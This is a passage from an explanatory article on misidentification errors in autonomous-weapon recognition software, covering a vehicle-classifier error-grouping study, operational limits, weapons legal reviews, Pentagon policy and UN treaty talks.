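An engineer can then compare the classifier's accuracy across the groups. The third step, subtracting the average features for each type of vehicle, lets the program group different vehicles in the same surroundings. Suppose howitzers average (0.6, 0.8) and lorries average (0.2, 0.6). If a howitzer in snow has features of (0.7, 0.5) and a lorry in snow has (0.3, 0.3), subtracting the averages leaves (0.1, −0.3) for both, so the program puts them in the same group.

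The researchers used four sets of pictures:

| Subject | Source | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 93 dog breeds | Websites | 8,040 |
| 18 types of military vehicle | Public photographs, mostly sharp and centred | About 50 per type |
| Military vehicles in Ukraine | Cut from three public videos | 289 |
| Military and civilian vehicles | Cut from 80 videos filmed in France and Norway | 1,813 |

The dog pictures tested the method on a subject the models knew well. The classifier was right 90% of the time, and the method found nine groups, including dogs in snow (94% right) and a group of 14 blurred or low-resolution pictures (71% right). A group of 14 would score this low by chance about 4% of the time, and the method examined nine groups, so this is weak evidence that the classifier does worse on such pictures. More than half of the pictures fitted no group.

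Artificially damaging the dog pictures cut accuracy to 38%. The method then sorted the damaged pictures into three groups that largely matched the kind of damage. It put simulated rain and snow in the same group and did not separate mild from severe damage.

The classifier's accuracy was 81% on the first Ukraine video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The groups of pictures mostly matched the videos, so the researchers learned little new from them. The classifier was least accurate, at 44%, on a group of 57 pictures that came almost entirely from the second video. GPT-5 mini's description of this group, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", left out the obvious problem, poor image quality.

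In these videos, poor footage seems to have reduced accuracy more than snow did. GPT-5 mini mentioned snow in its descriptions of three groups, and accuracy in those was between 79% and 100%. With only three videos, however, the type of vehicle and the location may also explain the difference. All three videos are public, so the classifier may have seen them in training, in which case its accuracy on new footage could be lower.

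Another weakness of the Ukraine test is that the classifier being tested was the same CLIP-type model that produced the features for grouping. If that model cannot distinguish two scenes, it may misclassify vehicles in one of them and also fail to put those errors in a separate group.

Alblas and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet justify fully automated validation. They expect the method to be more useful for helping analysts decide which errors to examine first.

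### Limits on area, weather and target

Limiting where a weapon may search can reduce errors more than improving its model. Suppose the commander limits the hypothetical detector's search to an area with the same ten military vehicles but only 40 civilian ones. The detector then produces nine correct alerts and two false ones, so the share of correct alerts rises from 15% to 82%. The commander needs another source of information about traffic in the area, and that traffic may change before the weapon arrives.

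A weather limit has to take distance into account. A rule that permits attacks "in light fog" could allow an attack on a nearby truck that the weapon sees fairly clearly, but also on a distant one that it sees very poorly. Fog can also form after launch, so the weapon would have to detect the change, a task at which Taylor and colleagues' weather estimators failed. An opponent that learns the rule can move its launchers in fog.

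Limiting a weapon to certain types of target works best when those targets, such as warships, resemble few civilian objects. But such a limit prevents armies from using the weapon in many of the situations where they want it.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews new weapons under its own rules.

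To judge how far a remedy reduces a weapon's recognition errors, an army needs test results from the conditions in which it expects to use the weapon. A weapon that recognises launchers in a desert may fail to recognise them in a snow-covered town, even with the same hardware and software. Retraining can also change which objects the weapon confuses, so lawyers and engineers have to decide which updates require a new review.

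The Pentagon is trying to speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth called for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also allows interim approvals if testing suggests the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the guidance in November.

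Ten days may be enough for the review if the reviewers already have good test results, because the period starts only when they have the information they need. What information they require matters more than how long they have. If they do not ask for results in fog, or on birds and balloons that resemble drones, they would not find these errors even with more time.

The memo also requires the armed services to accept one another's test results. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that they may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This avoids wasted work if the conditions are the same, but for recognition software, a move from a dry base to a foggy coast should count as a material change, even if the weapon is the same.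 The memo does not change existing rules on using counter-drone weapons or authorise violations of the law.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts some defensive systems and allows waivers for urgent military need.

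The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an opponent's countermeasures. A weapon must stay within limits on time, area and other operating conditions that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator. This rule could cover bad weather, but the directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum visibility.

The Pentagon has also begun to reorganise its work on such weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, under the name Project Agincourt. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, but says the office leading the project can already influence investment and testing. A further memo in December set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026,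 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in larger numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat provides the real weather and uncooperative opponents that most benchmarks lack, but it is a poor way to measure misidentification because the military often does not know what it hit. A drone that destroyed 20 vehicles might look successful even if several were tractors.

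### The UN talks

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

The member states instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the decision a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

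About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A single objection can block a decision, so the same disagreement could prevent a binding agreement in 2028. States that want one could negotiate it elsewhere, but the objecting countries could decline to join.

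### Restriction or better recognition?

The TNO results on the Ukraine videos support the ICRC's concern about unpredictable weapons, which is one part of its case for restriction. Even if a classifier's average accuracy is known, a commander cannot tell beforehand whether the next battlefield will resemble the video in which it was right 88% of the time or the one in which it was right 45% of the time. Limits on area and target type reduce the harm from such errors without requiring anyone to predict them.

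The case against strict limits is that better recognition could spare civilians. Software could detect a playground that an analyst overlooked, or a bus that has just entered the street. An army whose radio links are jammed may have no careful human operator to fall back on. If the army would otherwise shell the whole area, a drone that picks out one vehicle could kill fewer civilians, even if it is sometimes wrong. But the drone could kill more civilians if it replaces an operator with a clear view or makes possible an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

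Letting recognition software cancel attacks but never start them might satisfy both sides. Suppose people approve 100 attacks, ten of which would hit civilians. In clear air, the software recognises the civilians in seven of those ten cases and cancels the attacks, so three go ahead. It also wrongly cancels four or five of the other 90. In fog, it recognises the civilians in only three of the ten cases, so seven of those attacks go ahead, which is still fewer than the ten that would without the software.

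This benefit depends on people checking targets as carefully as they did before. If they rely on the software and approve 20 rather than ten attacks that would hit civilians, six would go ahead in clear air and 14 in fog. The safeguard would then save lives on clear days but lead to more deaths in fog. Officials described this kind of over-reliance to Bloomberg after the Minab strike.
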